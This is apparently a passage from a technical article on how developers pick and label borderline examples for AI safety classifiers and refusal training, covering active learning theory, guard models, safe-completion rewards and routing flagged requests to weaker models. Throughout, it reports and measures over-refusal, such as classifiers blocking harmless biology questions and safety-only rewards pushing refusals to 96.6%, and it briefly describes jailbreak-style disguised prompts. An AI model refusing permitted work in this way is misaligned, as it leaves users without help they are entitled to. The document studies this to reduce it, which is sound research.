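The same formula gives about 15 labels for a prompt that 75% of annotators would call harmful, and about 9,600 for one that 51% would. For a prompt at 55%, 384 labels settle whether most annotators would call it harmful only about half the time, because the observed share varies around 55%. An 80% chance of settling this takes about 784 labels.

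Knowing which side of the threshold this prompt falls on also matters little, because a model that gets it wrong disagrees with 55% of annotators instead of 45%. A search that homes in on the threshold can therefore use most of its labeling budget on prompts where labels are least informative and mistakes matter least.

*Minimax* results give the number of labels that the best possible method needs on the hardest problem of a given kind. They show how the saving in labels depends on α, the exponent in the Tsybakov noise condition, which is larger when fewer requests have nearly tied labels. The table applies Zhu and Nowak's rates for neural networks to a single harm score and a moderately smooth labelling probability, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. In the table, ε is the difference between the method's error rate and the lowest achievable error rate.

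| α | Random labels | Active learning | Saving at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ | none |
| 1 | 1/ε² | 1/ε^1.5 | 10 times fewer |
| 2 | 1/ε^1.67 | 1/ε | about 22 times fewer |

At α = 0, no active learning method can improve on the worst-case rate achieved by labeling randomly chosen examples. A developer can roughly gauge how close their data is to this case by having several people label the same random sample and counting the requests that split them almost evenly.

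The active column also assumes that the boundaries still under consideration disagree only within a small region, which shrinks as they improve. Zhu and Nowak measure this with a *disagreement coefficient*. When the coefficient is at its maximum, their guarantee for active learning is no better than the one for labeling randomly chosen examples.

Hanneke and Yang's result is more encouraging. For models of limited flexibility (finite VC dimension), the best active method eventually needs fewer labels than the best passive one at every noise level between the two extremes, whatever the distribution of the data. Their method requests repeated labels at the same point to estimate how noisy the answers are, and limits how many labels it uses on the noisiest points. Annotation teams can copy this by recording the disagreement and moving on when a prompt still splits annotators after five or ten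 labels.

*Noise-adaptive Margin-based Active Learning and Lower Bounds under Tsybakov Noise Condition* (Wang and Singh, 2016) gives a procedure that does not require the noise level in advance. It divides T labels evenly into ½·log₂T rounds, so 1,024 labels make five rounds of about 200. In the first round it labels random examples. In each later round it labels random examples from a band around the current boundary. It then considers boundaries close to the current one, picks the one that makes the fewest errors on those examples, and shrinks the band to less than half its width. Since each round draws at random from a whole band, a few wrong labels have little influence on the result.

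The proof covers linear boundaries and evenly distributed data, so it does not apply directly to language models. Wang and Singh also show that a learner allowed to invent its own examples could not achieve a better worst-case rate under this kind of noise. Writing new borderline requests makes up for a shortage of them but does not resolve annotators' disagreement about how to label them.

Another way to recover the saving in labels is to let the classifier abstain. Zhu and Nowak count an abstention as 0.49 of an error, slightly less than the 0.5 expected from a random guess. The number of labels then grows only as a power of log(1/ε), even with no limit on the noise, because the learner no longer has to work out which label is more likely when the two are almost equally likely.

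### Distance from the threshold and uncertainty

A probability near 0.5 can mean that annotators disagree about requests of this kind, or that the training set contains nothing similar. More labels are useful mainly in the second case, but u(x) is the same in both. A better rule needs two numbers for each request, an estimate of its harm score and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is.

*Level set estimation* uses such rules. Its aim is to find where an unknown function lies above a threshold γ, with as few measurements as possible. A statistical model called a Gaussian process supplies an estimate μ(x) for each input and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near inputs already measured and large far from them. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, describe the *straddle rule*, which Bryan and colleagues proposed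 in 2005. It selects the input with the highest value of

βσ(x) − |μ(x) − γ|.

The first term raises the score as uncertainty grows, and the second lowers it as μ(x) moves away from the threshold. Bryan and colleagues set β to 1.96, so the score is positive exactly when the 95% interval around μ(x) contains γ. The table applies the rule to four requests with γ = 0.5.

| Estimate μ | Uncertainty σ | Chance that the estimate is on the wrong side | Straddle score |
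|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.02 | 16% | 0.019 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 16% | 0.192 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | under 0.01% | −0.204 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 13% | 0.286 |

Nearness to the threshold alone is the wrong criterion for choosing which request to label. A developer who used it would label the request at 0.52, although its score is already known to within a few hundredths. The straddle rule gives the request at 0.70 a value ten times as high. Both estimates are one standard deviation from the threshold, so they are equally likely to be on the wrong side, but the error at 0.70 could be much larger, and a label there reduces uncertainty about more of the surrounding requests. The last request has the highest straddle value, even though it is tied for farthest from the threshold.

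A language model does not output σ(x) directly. One rough substitute is to train several copies on different random parts of the data and measure how much their scores for the same request vary.

The choice of β affects which points the rule selects. Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms*, tried the rule on a curve that rises above the threshold in two separate places, starting from one of them. With β = 1, the rule selected only points whose estimates were close to the threshold. With β = 10, the distance term had little effect and the points were almost evenly spaced.

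Earlier theory required β to grow to about 6.3 by the hundredth round with 1,000 candidates, which is too cautious to work well in practice. Inatsu and colleagues instead draw β² at random in each round from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. β then averages 1.25 and exceeds 1.96 in about 15% of rounds, so most labels go to points near the threshold and a few to uncertain regions farther away. They prove that the expected loss from misclassified points falls to zero, and in their experiments the randomised rule did at least as well as existing methods.

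The straddle rule labels too many points at the edges of the input space, a weakness that Bryan and colleagues had already noticed. Uncertainty is high there because an edge point has neighbours on only one side, but labelling it gives little information about the rest of the space. For a safety classifier, the equivalent of an edge point is probably a request unlike anything else in the pool, such as garbled text.

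Letham and colleagues avoid the problem by looking one step ahead. For each candidate, they compute how each possible label would change the model's expected errors over the whole input space, then choose the candidate they expect to reduce those errors most. In their example, rules like this selected interior points near the threshold, while rules that measured a label's effect only at the candidate itself still tended to select points at the edges.

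### Difficult examples for guard models

Developers of guard models often look for difficult examples in data that already have labels. They run a trained guard several times on each example and treat inconsistent answers as a sign that the example lies near the learned boundary. This requires no new labels, so developers only have to decide which examples to train on more.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (*Safety Through Reasoning*, 2025) tested this on an eight-billion-parameter guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They ran it four times on each prompt in WildGuardMix, a public safety data set, and it classified 85% of the prompts correctly all four times. They treated prompts with two or three correct verdicts as difficult, added these to the original training set, and fine-tuned the guard again.

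The gain in F1 score was small; Sreedhar and colleagues put it at 0.5%. F1 combines the share of harmful items that the guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Average F1 on the safety tests was 0.848, compared with 0.841 for a guard trained once on the full data set. Most of the improvement was on model responses (0.836 to 0.846) rather than user prompts (0.846 to 0.849), and the average on tests with custom policies fell from 0.878 to 0.875. Scores for guards trained on different random sets of 5,000 examples varied by about as much as the gain, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The experiment also had no control group that received the same extra training on randomly chosen examples, so the gain may not have come from the difficulty of the examples.

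Reinforcement learning on the difficult examples made the guard worse. In the best run, F1 fell by 1.1% on average. It rose by 1% on one test of model responses and fell by 1% to 2% on all the others. The guards trained this way also tended to miss more harmful content.

The results may be weak partly because there was little room to improve. A guard trained on 5,000 random examples already matched one trained on the whole data set. The tests also average over many easy cases, so an improvement near the boundary might barely change the overall score.

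### Noise mistaken for difficulty

An example that the model always gets wrong is harder to interpret than one with mixed results, because either its label or the rule the model learned may be wrong. To separate difficulty from annotation noise, Sreedhar and colleagues did not repeat examples with fewer than two correct verdicts. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) instead discards the 20% of examples with the highest loss as likely outliers, then keeps only the remaining examples with above-average loss. The 20% figure is a rule of thumb. If only 3% of the labels are wrong, at least 17 of every 20 discarded examples have correct labels.

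*DT-Guard* (2026) runs the guard model three times on each example and skips those the model gets right every time. It turns examples with mixed results into preference pairs. For examples the model always gets wrong, it adds supervised training with written reasoning that leads to the correct verdict. *GuardReasoner* (2025) trains only on examples with mixed results and gives more weight to those with more errors. It also collects mixed examples from several guard models trained on different parts of the data, because each model struggles with different examples.

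Discarding consistent errors is risky when the learned boundary is sharp but misplaced. In the earlier example, with the boundary at 0.45 instead of 0.5 and a steepness of k = 200, four runs on a harmless request at 0.48 will almost certainly all end in refusal, so the filter will discard the request as noise. With a blurred boundary at the same place (k = 20), the request has a 43% chance of getting two or three correct verdicts and counting as difficult. Selecting examples with mixed results therefore helps find where the boundary is blurred, but it can miss a placement error entirely. Jordan's finding that most refusals of harmless requests are stable suggests that this is common.

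Relabelling an example can show whether its label or the learned boundary is wrong. If new annotators who have not seen the original label disagree with it, the developer should correct it. If they agree with it, the example shows where the boundary is misplaced and belongs in the training set, perhaps with a higher weight.

### Selecting from one side only

Difficult examples can also shift the boundary if they all come from the same side. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) compared selected and random examples in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They took 5,000 harmful prompts disguised by role play or similar framing, sampled 64 answers to each from the model they wanted to train, and had three judge models vote on whether each answer was harmful. For an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, 2,388 prompts sometimes produced harmful answers, 2,607 never did, and 5 always did.

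They then trained one copy of the model on the hardest half of the 2,388 prompts and another on a random half, using the model's own safe answers as targets. Both copies also received the same harmless prompts with similar framing, one for each harmful prompt. They repeated the experiment with a three-billion-parameter model.

| | 8B: original | 8B: random half | 8B: hardest half | 3B: original | 3B: random half | 3B: hardest half |
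|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (WildJailbreak) | 11.5% | 7.9% | 5.1% | 20.1% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| Disguised harmless prompts refused (WildJailbreak) | 22.4% | 30.0% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 52.4% | 66.2% |
| Disguised harmless prompts refused (WildGuardMix) | 20.2% | 39.8% | 51.2% | 21.8% | 54.5% | 72.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts refused (WildGuardMix) | 4.5% | 16.7% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 13.7% | 19.0% |

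Choosing the hardest prompts cut harmful answers by about three percentage points in both models, but it raised refusals of disguised harmless prompts by 11 to 19 points. On the 8B model, the log-odds of a safe answer to a harmful prompt rose by 0.47, while the log-odds of refusing a disguised harmless prompt rose by 0.81 on one test and 0.46 on the other. The boundary had moved towards the harmless side, without the model getting better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The gap calculation predicts this shift when only the harmful examples get closer to the boundary.

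Gupta and colleagues ranked only the harmful prompts. A fairer design would select both the harmful prompts that the model most often answers and the harmless prompts that it most often refuses.

Google's advertising team selects examples from both sides of the boundary. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025), a language model first labels a large set of adverts as, for example, clickbait or harmless. The team groups the adverts within each label by similarity, looks for groups that overlap, and finds the closest pairs of adverts with different labels. Experts then label these pairs. When there are too many, the team prioritises pairs that cover more of the search space. It uses some of the new labels for training and the rest for evaluation, and repeats the process until the model stops improving.

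They compared this with training on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. Scores are given as Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Agreement with experts | About 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 450 selected expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25B model, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25B model, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 1.8B model, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
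| 1.8B model, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |

For the larger model, a few hundred selected labels worked much better than 100,000 ordinary ones. For the smaller model, they worked about equally well, with far fewer labels. However, the selected examples also had better labels. The crowd workers' agreement with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.81 and 0.78. The class balance differed too, with about 5% positive examples in the crowd data and 40% in the selected data. A comparison with a few hundred random adverts labelled by the same experts would show how much the selection contributed. Krause and Chang say their method reliably beats crowdsourced data only when label quality exceeds a kappa of about 0.8.

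### Regions that the selection never reaches

Uncertainty sampling corrects a misplaced boundary well when the errors are close to it. If the boundary is at 0.45 and the threshold is at 0.5, the model's predictions are least certain for requests near 0.45. Annotators mark these requests as harmless, and retraining moves the boundary up. But a confident error in an isolated pocket never reaches the annotators. If the model gives the Python question a 99% chance of refusal, the question's uncertainty is 0.01, so it goes to the back of the queue, along with every other harmless request that the model confidently refuses.

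Labeling some requests at random gives a developer a chance of finding such pockets. The developer needs about 300 random labels for a 95% chance of drawing at least one request from a pocket that makes up 1% of the pool. For a pocket of 0.01%, that rises to about 30,000, so random sampling is too expensive for the rarest subjects. For those, it is better to search for requests similar to a known example, or to write them. User complaints about refusals are another source, since they do not depend on the model's confidence.

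### A labelled set with the wrong frequencies

Selection also makes the labelled set unrepresentative of ordinary traffic. About 40% of the adverts that Krause and Chang selected were clickbait, compared with fewer than 1% of adverts in ordinary traffic. Using the first figure as an estimate of the second would overstate it at least fortyfold. Error rates on the selected examples are also misleading, because the selection favours cases that are hard for the model.

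The choice of examples affects the boundary less directly. Choosing requests without looking at their labels does not change how annotators would label each one, so a flexible enough model can still learn the right boundary. A simpler model cannot fit every region well, so it fits the heavily sampled ones at the expense of the rest.

If every request has a known, non-zero chance of being selected for labelling, weighting can recover the true frequencies. Suppose a pool of 100,000 requests includes 1,000 that the model is unsure about. A developer labels 500 of these at random and finds 100 harmful ones, then labels 495 of the other 99,000 at random and finds one. Each labelled request represents 2 requests in the first group and 200 in the second, so the estimate is 200 + 200 = 400 harmful requests, or 0.4% of the pool. The unweighted share in the labelled set is about 10%. Half of the estimate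 rests on the single harmful request found in the second group, so a developer who wants to measure how much harmful content there is should label more of that group next. Labelling only the most uncertain requests makes this correction impossible, because the others have no chance of being selected.

The data set's documentation should therefore include the selection rule. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) recommends documenting the rule, keeping it under version control, and rechecking the labelled data's coverage before training whenever the rule changes. For a safety boundary, the useful details to record are the version of the model that scored the pool, the rule and its settings, the share of requests chosen at random, and each request's chance of selection.

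## Labelling requests that have no clear right answer

Careful annotators still disagree about some requests after five or ten labels. When a shopkeeper asks how thieves usually steal from shops, one annotator thinks of the shopkeeper and marks the question "answer", while another thinks of everyone else who could send the same words and marks it "refuse", though neither has misread it. Collecting more labels would measure the disagreement more precisely, but it would be expensive, and the developer would still have to decide what to train the model to do.

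Developers can force a label by majority vote, add a third class for doubtful cases, rewrite the policy until fewer cases are doubtful, or stop treating the decision as a choice between answering and refusing.

### Majority votes

Suppose the share of annotators who call a request harmful follows the logistic curve with k = 20 and reaches one half at 0.5. A single annotator then votes "refuse" on a request at 0.45 27% of the time. A majority of three does so 18% of the time, and a majority of five 12%. Majority voting therefore makes the labels switch more sharply than individual opinions do.

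Majority voting does not change where the boundary falls. The labels still switch at the score where half the annotators would refuse, which is the intended threshold only if the annotators as a group apply the policy as its owner meant it. If they are more cautious and their midpoint is 0.45, below the intended threshold, extra votes only make the labels switch more consistently at 0.45. A model trained on these labels will over-refuse but still score well when tested against them.

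Other voting rules do move the boundary. If one objection out of three is enough for "refuse", the midpoint drops from 0.5 to 0.433, and if all three annotators must object, it rises to 0.567. A team that labels doubtful requests "refuse" out of caution has therefore chosen a lower threshold, perhaps without noticing. The discriminator in *FalseReject* leans the other way, towards "safe".

The argument for majority labels is that a deployed system must make a yes-or-no decision about every request, and these labels match that decision. But a two-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous one, so training pushes the model to be as confident about the shopkeeper's request as about a request for a bomb recipe. For a guard model, a developer can avoid this by using the share of votes as the target, for example a two-thirds probability of "unsafe". This works badly for a language model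 that writes its own refusals, because it would learn to refuse the shopkeeper's request two times in three.

### Three-class guard models

The Qwen team, which develops the Qwen language models, describes a guard with a middle class in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The guard labels content "controversial" when its harmfulness depends on context or when different applications would judge it differently. Few examples in the human-annotated or generated data fitted this description, so the team created the class by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. In a preliminary experiment, doubling the proportion of safe examples from an even balance had made a guard more permissive, and some borderline test items had switched from unsafe to safe. The team used this effect as follows:

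1. Split the training data into two halves.
2. Train two guards on one half with different ratios of safe to unsafe examples, tuned on a validation set so that one guard is strict and the other loose.
3. Run both guards on the other half and label an item "controversial" if their verdicts conflict.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

The team then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct labelling errors.

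The earlier formula, ln(r)/k, suggests that if the two guards' ratios differ by a factor of four, their boundaries lie ln(4)/k apart, which is 0.069 for k = 20 and 0.0069 for k = 200. The procedure labels every request between the boundaries controversial. The width of this class depends on the chosen ratios and on how blurred the guards are, and only indirectly on how much people disagree. Guards are probably more blurred where their training labels conflict, so the procedure is a reasonable substitute for asking people. But if both guards confidently misjudge the question about killing a Python process, the procedure will not label it controversial.

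An operator can run the finished guard in strict mode, which treats controversial items as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats them as safe. The table gives F1 scores for the four-billion-parameter version.

| Test | Two classes | Three classes, strict | Three classes, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis (prompts) | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
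| WildGuardTest (prompts) | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| SafeRLHF (responses) | 67.9 | 70.0 | 63.2 |

The test sets follow different policies, and a two-class guard must apply one compromise between them. The three-class guard beats it on each of these tests, but only in the mode that suits the test. A two-class guard with its cut-off adjusted for each test might do as well, but the comparison does not include one. Using the wrong mode can also lower scores sharply. On a multilingual set of toxic prompts, the largest guard averaged 83.9 in strict mode and 43.9 in loose mode across 30 of the less common languages.

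*DT-Guard* builds its middle class, "borderline", from split votes. GLM-5.1, a language model, judges each example from a pool of existing safety data, and the example keeps its original label if the verdict matches. If it doesn't, GLM-5.1 judges the example three more times. Experts check unanimous verdicts, while examples with a two-to-one split become borderline. The final training set has 811,897 examples, of which 44,763 (5.51%) are borderline. The developers balanced the data towards a target of about 5%, so this share doesn't show how common doubtful cases are. The votes come from repeated runs of one model, so they measure that model's inconsistency rather than disagreement between people.

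The procedure also misses many unstable examples. Suppose a request's original label is "unsafe", and GLM-5.1 would judge it unsafe in 60% of runs and safe in the rest. The first verdict has a 60% chance of agreeing with the label, in which case no vote takes place. Overall, the request has only a 29% chance of being labelled borderline.

*DT-Guard* offers some evidence that the borderline label is useful during training. Average F1 was 0.860 when all borderline examples and half of the others came with written reasoning, 0.840 when a random half of all examples did, and 0.856 when none did. None of the training variants removes the borderline label, so the label's own contribution is unknown.

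A middle class, "controversial", lets an operator change the policy without retraining, or send doubtful cases to a person. But the developer then has to place two boundaries instead of one, and borderline examples are scarce for both. Annotators who could not agree whether the shopkeeper's question was harmful may also disagree about whether it is controversial.

### Rewriting the policy

Annotators sometimes disagree only because the policy is vague. The policy's owner may not have decided the matter either, and may notice this only when a difficult case comes up. In *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) interviewed five content moderation experts, who said they refine their definitions by searching for borderline images and thinking about them. The researchers then built a system to help with this search.

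A user starts with a loose concept, such as "healthy food". The system breaks it into narrower concepts, shows matching images, and asks the user which ones to include or exclude. It then looks for images that the current definition leaves in doubt, such as salads with a lot of mayonnaise, and groups them by what makes them ambiguous. The user labels a group and explains any disagreement with the classifier, for example by saying that a light drizzle of dressing is acceptable. The system proposes new wordings of the definition, keeps the one that best reproduces all the user's labels so far, and lets the user edit it. The definition serves as the classifier's prompt, so clarifying it changes the classifier directly.

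Wang and colleagues rejected uncertainty sampling for finding ambiguous images because their models are often confident about images that people find ambiguous and unsure about images that people find easy. Instead, they have a language model reason about which cases the definition leaves open.

In eighteen 90-minute sessions, F1 was 7.5% higher than with a method that breaks concepts down automatically, and more than 3% higher than when participants refined their definitions by hand. These scores measure how well a classifier matches one person's view, since a subjective concept has no other correct answer, so they do not show that two people would reach the same definition. The study used images, so its gains may not carry over to requests.

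The same approach could still help with the shopkeeper. A developer could show the policy owner a series of questions that differ only in how specific they are, from common shoplifting methods, to ways of defeating security tags in general, to ways of defeating one particular tag. The owner's answers might lead to a rule that allows the first two and forbids the last. Annotators would then have to relabel older examples that contradict the rule. If some annotators understand the rule but still think it is wrong, better wording will not make them agree, and the owner will have to overrule them.

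### Rewarding the safest helpful answer

Even with a clear policy, a model will get requests whose purpose is unknown. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse harmful requests, fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, evaluates the answer rather than the request.

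Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows. One reward model scores each answer's helpfulness, h, and another scores its safety, s, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation of the policy gets s = 0, and a minor or borderline one gets a value in between. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's underlying goal in a safer way. The reward is the product,

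r = h · s.

The scores in this table are invented to show how the product works.

| Answer to a dual-use request | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Guidance with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

General guidance scores six times as high as a bare refusal, so training encourages the model to help as far as the policy allows. The last row shows a weakness in the formula, because extra helpfulness can offset a small violation. Lowering the safety score s from 1 to 0.7 still increases the reward if the helpfulness score h rises by more than 43%. The training works as intended only if the safety model penalizes violations heavily enough.

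The Qwen team closes this loophole differently. Its reward is at most −10 for an unsafe answer and at most −5 for a refusal, while any other answer earns its helpfulness score. Helpfulness therefore cannot make up for an unsafe answer, but the reward again depends on a yes-or-no verdict from the guard. When the team rewarded safety alone on a four-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. With the combined reward, the refusal rate fell to 5.3% and the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 86.5%.

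OpenAI tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. When it compared two models that differed only in their safety training, the safe-completion model gave safe answers to dual-use prompts more often, and its safe answers were slightly more helpful. GPT-5 gave safe answers to dual-use prompts 9 percentage points more often than o3, but these two models differ in many other ways.

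Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. These judgements are better evidence of helpfulness than the automatic scores, which run from 1 to 4, with a bare refusal scoring 1 by definition. On malicious prompts, the safe-completion model scored more than a point higher on that scale, but any refusal that added safety advice would have earned a 2.

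### A threshold on the answer

Safe completion may only move the threshold from the request to the answer. OpenAI's revised policy on wrongdoing forbids "meaningful facilitation", which means materially lowering the barrier to a harmful act. The policy allows a broad overview of car thieves' well-known methods but not highly actionable instructions. Annotators can disagree about where an overview ends and such instructions begin, just as they disagree about the shopkeeper. In OpenAI's evaluation, the automatic grader must still label every borderline answer either safe or unsafe. Part of the old boundary based on the request also remains, since the model should refuse users who state a clear intent to do harm, even when the information itself would be allowed.

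The objection is right that a threshold remains, but the new one has practical advantages. An annotator can read the whole response but cannot see the user's intent. The Qwen team found that existing data sets contradict one another more about prompts than about responses, which suggests that people agree more easily on responses.

Mistakes also tend to be smaller. A model that misjudges how much detail to give may reveal only a little too much, while one that wrongly decides to comply may give the user everything they asked for. OpenAI tested this on 620 prompts related to biological risk, using a model to grade how harmful each unsafe answer was. The grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Unsafe answers also became less severe in the controlled comparison on the wider set of prompts, so the change in training probably explains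 part of the difference.

The harm done by slightly too much detail depends on the subject. If harm grows steadily with detail, an answer just over the limit does little damage. But when an attacker lacks only one step, the answer that supplies it may do nearly all the damage. Subjects where this can happen need a stricter limit on detail.

Safe completion still requires borderline examples, because the safety reward model has to learn its own boundary from answers close to it. The most informative examples are probably pairs of answers to the same request, where one answer includes a detail that the other leaves out.

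### Sending the request to a weaker model

A developer can also send the unchanged request to a different model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it put classifiers in front of the model to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers the flagged requests, and the user is told. This is meant to give an attacker less help while still giving a biology student a good answer.

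Routing makes a false alarm cheaper, and this affects where the boundary should go. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of letting the strong model answer a harmful request, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when p·H exceeds (1 − p)·C, that is, when

p > C / (C + H).

If H is 9 and C is 1, the developer should block requests with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If routing reduces C to 0.2, and the weaker model gives attackers no useful help, the threshold drops to about 2%. Routing justifies more false alarms because each one does less damage.

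In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway, and says it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. When a classifier blocks a harmless request inside the margin, the block is a false positive for the user, but the developer intended it. More borderline examples would not fix this kind of over-refusal unless the developer first decided to narrow the margin.

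According to the launch announcement, the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes correct detections, so it is not a false-positive rate, and the announcement does not give the share of alarms that were false. If a classifier triggered in 4% of sessions and only 0.4% of sessions contained something the developer wanted to catch, at least nine in ten of the triggered sessions would be false alarms.

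An anonymous and undated test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, found that the classifiers blocked 43 of 120 academic multiple-choice questions. They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics or computer security. Half of the questions came from biology, chemistry and medicine, so the overall rate of 36% is a poor guide to ordinary use. The test used Anthropic's coding tool, which returned an error message for a blocked question instead of an answer from the weaker model, so routing makes false alarms less disruptive only in products that implement it.

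According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked so that it could release it sooner. The company then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier, a large-scale example of fixing the policy before the data. In its own tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often, but Anthropic gives no absolute rate and does not separate the effect of the new rules from that of the new data. Requests in dual-use areas such as virology and toxicology still go to the weaker model.

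Users also need to know which model has answered. Anthropic at first hid a Fable 5 safeguard that, according to Fortune (2026), moved people to a less capable model if they were using Fable 5 to build their own AI. The company made the switch visible after complaints. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It called the decision to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". Routing also hinders outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

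Anthropic again chose a wide margin for the later Fable 5.1, with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. According to an Anthropic help page, some requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also go to a less capable model, and the company is starting to consider signals of how trustworthy an account is. Such signals could help with requests like the shopkeeper's, where the wording alone doesn't give annotators enough information to agree. A developer who uses these signals should also show them to annotators, because a label based only on the text may be wrong for the person who sent it.

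## Deciding how many borderline examples to train on

After settling the policy and the labels, a developer has to choose how many refusals to train on and how many helpful answers to harmless requests that look harmful. Few published experiments vary both numbers. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* to choose the proportions of Less is Safer, a training set of 2,400 examples.

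### How Less is Safer was made

The refusal half comes from TRIDENT-Edge, an existing collection of about 19,000 harmful requests with safe answers. To choose among them, Li and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's hidden state into many features, some of which respond to a recognisable subject such as biological weapons. They treated a feature as safety-related if it was active more often on harmful requests than on ordinary instructions. They repeatedly picked the request that added the most new safety features per word. Without dividing by length, the procedure would favour long jailbreak prompts.

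The over-refusal half starts from OR-Bench prompts, most of which are too mild to trouble a model. Four roles turn them into harder ones:

1. A generator rewrites the prompt so that it looks more alarming.
2. A guard model, Qwen3Guard, classifies the result. If it labels the prompt safe, the generator tries again.
3. If the guard labels the prompt unsafe or controversial, a judge decides whether it is really harmful. If it is, the generator revises it in the light of the judge's reason.
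4. Once the judge accepts a prompt, a writer answers the harmless part and adds a caution about the rest.

Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash plays the generator, the judge and the writer.

One seed prompt asked about camouflaging skin imperfections. The generator first wrote a question about covering lines on the forearms for a play, and the guard classified it as safe. The next version asked about hiding marks on the wrists so that a teacher would not report self-harm, and the judge rejected it as too harmful. After two more failures, the loop accepted a question from someone who wants to cover scratches from a broken bracelet to avoid being flagged as a safety risk. The training answer gives make-up advice and the number of a crisis line.

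The version before that one also had an innocent explanation, practice for a film role, and the judge rejected it. The intended threshold in this data set therefore depends on how one model classifies very similar sentences. The loop also searches for prompts near Qwen3Guard's boundary, which may not be near the boundary of the model being trained. A professional annotator checked 200 of the finished prompts and found 91% suitable. The rest were either harmful or not alarming at all, and at that rate, the full set would contain about a hundred unsuitable prompts.

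### Reading the grid

Li and colleagues began with refusals alone. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B that could follow instructions but had no safety training, then tested it on 2,000 harmful and 500 harmless prompts.

| Refusal examples | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 12.2% |

Unsafe answers fell quickly up to about 1,000 examples and slowly after that. Over-refusal stayed between 11% and 13% even as the number of refusals in the training data tripled. The gap calculation predicts something similar, because once refusals far outnumber harmless examples near the boundary, adding more barely moves it. On five public tests, a model trained on 2,400 random TRIDENT-Edge examples refused 52% of harmless prompts on average, and one trained on all 19,000 refused 49%. Collecting fewer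 refusals would not have solved over-refusal anywhere in this range.

They then added over-refusal data. Each cell below gives unsafe answers first and over-refusal second.

| Refusals | 600 over-refusal examples | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.90% / 3.2% | 1.95% / 2.0% | 1.55% / 2.2% | 1.60% / 1.2% | 1.50% / 1.0% |
| 1,200 | 1.45% / 4.0% | 1.45% / 2.8% | 1.10% / 2.8% | 1.10% / 1.4% | 1.20% / 1.8% |
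| 1,400 | 1.15% / 5.0% | 1.10% / 2.4% | 1.10% / 4.2% | 1.10% / 2.0% | 1.05% / 1.6% |

With 1,200 refusals, the first 600 over-refusal examples reduced over-refusal more than the next 600 did. They cut it from 12.0% to 4.0%, while unsafe answers rose from 0.85% to 1.45%. The next 600 cut over-refusal to 1.4%, and unsafe answers fell to 1.10%.

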